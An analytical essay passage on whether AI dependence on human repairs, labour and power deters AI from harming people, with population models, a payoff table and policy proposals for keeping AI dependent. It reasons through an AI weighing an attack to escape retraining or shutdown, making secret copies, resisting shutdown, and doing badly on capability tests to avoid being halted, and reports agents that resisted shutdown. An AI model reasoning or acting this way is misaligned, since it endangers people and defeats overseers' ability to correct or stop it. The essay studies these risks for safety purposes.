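Lo and Zhao model a slower kind of harm, in which human and AI populations affect each other's growth. AI systems that share weights and infrastructure can all fail at once, and people repair them. Some AI activity benefits people and some harms them. The systems that recover and spread fastest become the most common, even if none of them thinks about survival or decides to cooperate.

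In one simulation, the AI systems couldn't repair themselves. Only 20% of their activity benefited people, whereas people needed 32% to keep their numbers up as AI became more common. The human population shrank, leaving fewer people to repair the AI after each failure. The AI population then collapsed, and the human population recovered. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, an AI that relies entirely on human repairs can't drive human numbers to zero, but their result doesn't rule out a long and severe decline before the recovery.

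When AI systems could partly repair themselves, the outcome depended on luck. People reached a secure position within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. If few failures happened early on, AI spread before people were numerous enough to influence it, and people died out while AI kept growing. Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. AI's dependence on people also protects them only against gradual harm. If an AI released a deadly virus, the loss of its repair crews might make it collapse too late to save anyone.

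### When an attack looks worth the risk

The argument that attacking people would be suicide for an AI assumes that it would be safe if it didn't attack, which the AI might not believe. Suppose it sees a 90% chance that its operators will retrain or replace it, and a 20% chance that it could survive without people. Cooperating gives it a 10% chance of continuing unchanged, so attacking looks twice as good. If it expected a 60% chance of being left alone, cooperating would look better. Dependence on people therefore deters an AI less when it expects them to shut it down.

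The AI's estimate could also be wrong. If its true chance of surviving without people is 1% but it believes it is 20%, it will attack and almost certainly destroy itself too. AI Impacts treats uncertainty about untested skills as a reason for an AI to hold back. A careful AI probably would, but a careless one wouldn't notice the uncertainty. Today's agents give little reason to count on good judgement about supplies. The one running the Stockholm café, for example, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves.

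An AI might also harm the people it needs by mistake. It could shut down a port to hurt one country and later find out that the factories making its chips used a chemical shipped through that port. Even people don't know these supply chains well.

### Deterrence requires something to lose

The argument that dependence deters an AI assumes that the AI wants to keep running, if only to reach some other goal. AI Impacts states this assumption and restricts the argument to AI with long-term goals. Richards and colleagues also assume it when they expect a superintelligence to preserve people for its own benefit. The argument is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that the same system has no drive to survive.

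A defender could reply that people are safe whether or not the AI values its survival. If it does, it won't destroy the people who maintain it, and if it doesn't, it won't resist when they switch it off. This is a better argument than listing the two claims together, but each half has a gap.

| | Needs people | Doesn't need people |
|---|---|---|
| Values staying in operation | It has a reason not to kill everyone, but also a reason to resist shutdown and to make people replaceable | Only concern for people, or damage they can still do to it, holds it back |
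| Doesn't value staying in operation | People can switch it off without a fight, and it will stop if its upkeep ends, but nothing deters it before then | People can switch it off without a fight if they can reach it, but it won't stop for lack of upkeep |

People have the most bargaining power over an AI when it values its continued operation and needs them for it. They can offer to keep it running in return for good behaviour. But the AI also gains from anything that makes it less dependent on them, such as a secret copy of itself or a robot workforce, and meanwhile it has a reason to prevent a shutdown.

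If an AI stops needing people, they can still threaten to damage it. Mohseni finds that such threats can restrain an AI that is indifferent to people only if the damage would be large compared with what the AI produces, so the threats become less effective as its output grows. Once they no longer work, people's safety depends on the AI caring about them.

The Hugging Face agents needed people, but this did not restrain them because they were trying to pass a test rather than to survive. AI Impacts argues that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power or kill everyone. That seems right for an AI acting on its own plans, but the argument is less reassuring if a person has ordered an attack or if the harm is a by-product of a short task.

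An AI that does want to stay on until it finishes its task is also harder to deter if the task is short. If the task takes an hour, the AI loses nothing by harming people whose work it would need next month. In the shutdown experiments, the agents that resisted mostly seemed to be trying to finish a job, so the threat of a grid failure in a few days might do little to deter them.

A system that neither needs people nor values its own operation would be like a landmine, which stays dangerous for decades without upkeep and doesn't resist being disarmed. People are safe from it only if they find it and stop it.

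### Keeping AI dependent on purpose

If AI's dependence gives people some protection, they could try to preserve it. Mohseni recommends tracking both how capable AI is and how much of what it needs, such as labour, chips and power, still requires humans. A capable AI that expects people to halt it has a reason to do badly on tests of its abilities, but it would have more trouble hiding a factory that runs without staff.

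Other proposals would limit AI itself. *Close the Gates* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues against building general-purpose AI that exceeds human abilities. The related campaign Keep the Future Human promotes "Tool AI" instead of autonomous systems that replace people. In a 2023 talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman discussed keeping people involved even if AI systems mostly do what their makers intend. These proposals are mainly about who makes decisions. To keep AI dependent on human labor, a government would also need rules for physical work, such as requiring people to operate power stations and chip factories.

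A law requiring power stations to keep human staff could cost them little. A one-gigawatt station that runs 60% of the time and sells its electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour earns about $263 million a year. If machines could do all the work but the law required 50 human staff at $150,000 each, the staff would cost $7.5 million a year, or about 3% of revenue. The AI would depend on them only if they did more than watch screens and had real control, including manual switches that it couldn't override.

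The policy would have much greater drawbacks if it applied to all of industry. Davidson and Hadshar thought AI might raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, so people could keep operating the machinery and still become much richer. But they would give up the further growth that fully automated factories could bring, and some dangerous jobs would still need people. Aguirre thinks people could get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI that stays within his limits, and could develop the rest slowly and deliberately. Schulman points out that companies run by AI might operate much faster than those that wait for people, a drawback that is harder to avoid.

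Competition between countries could make it too hard to hold back from a rapid robot-driven expansion. Shulman says that a major power that stayed out would be helpless against a rival that had gone through it. A country with a lead of a year or two could hold back, but the pressure to expand would grow as others caught up, so an international agreement would have to come early. Such an agreement would be easier to verify than a limit on software, because inspectors can count robots and visit factories.

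People would also have to use the leverage they kept. In Lo and Zhao's model, dependence encourages AI to help people only if they preferentially repair the systems that have benefited them. Checking which systems those are takes effort, and people who don't check share the benefits. A company that restarted its most profitable system after every failure, without checking what it had done, would get little protection from the system's need for repairs.
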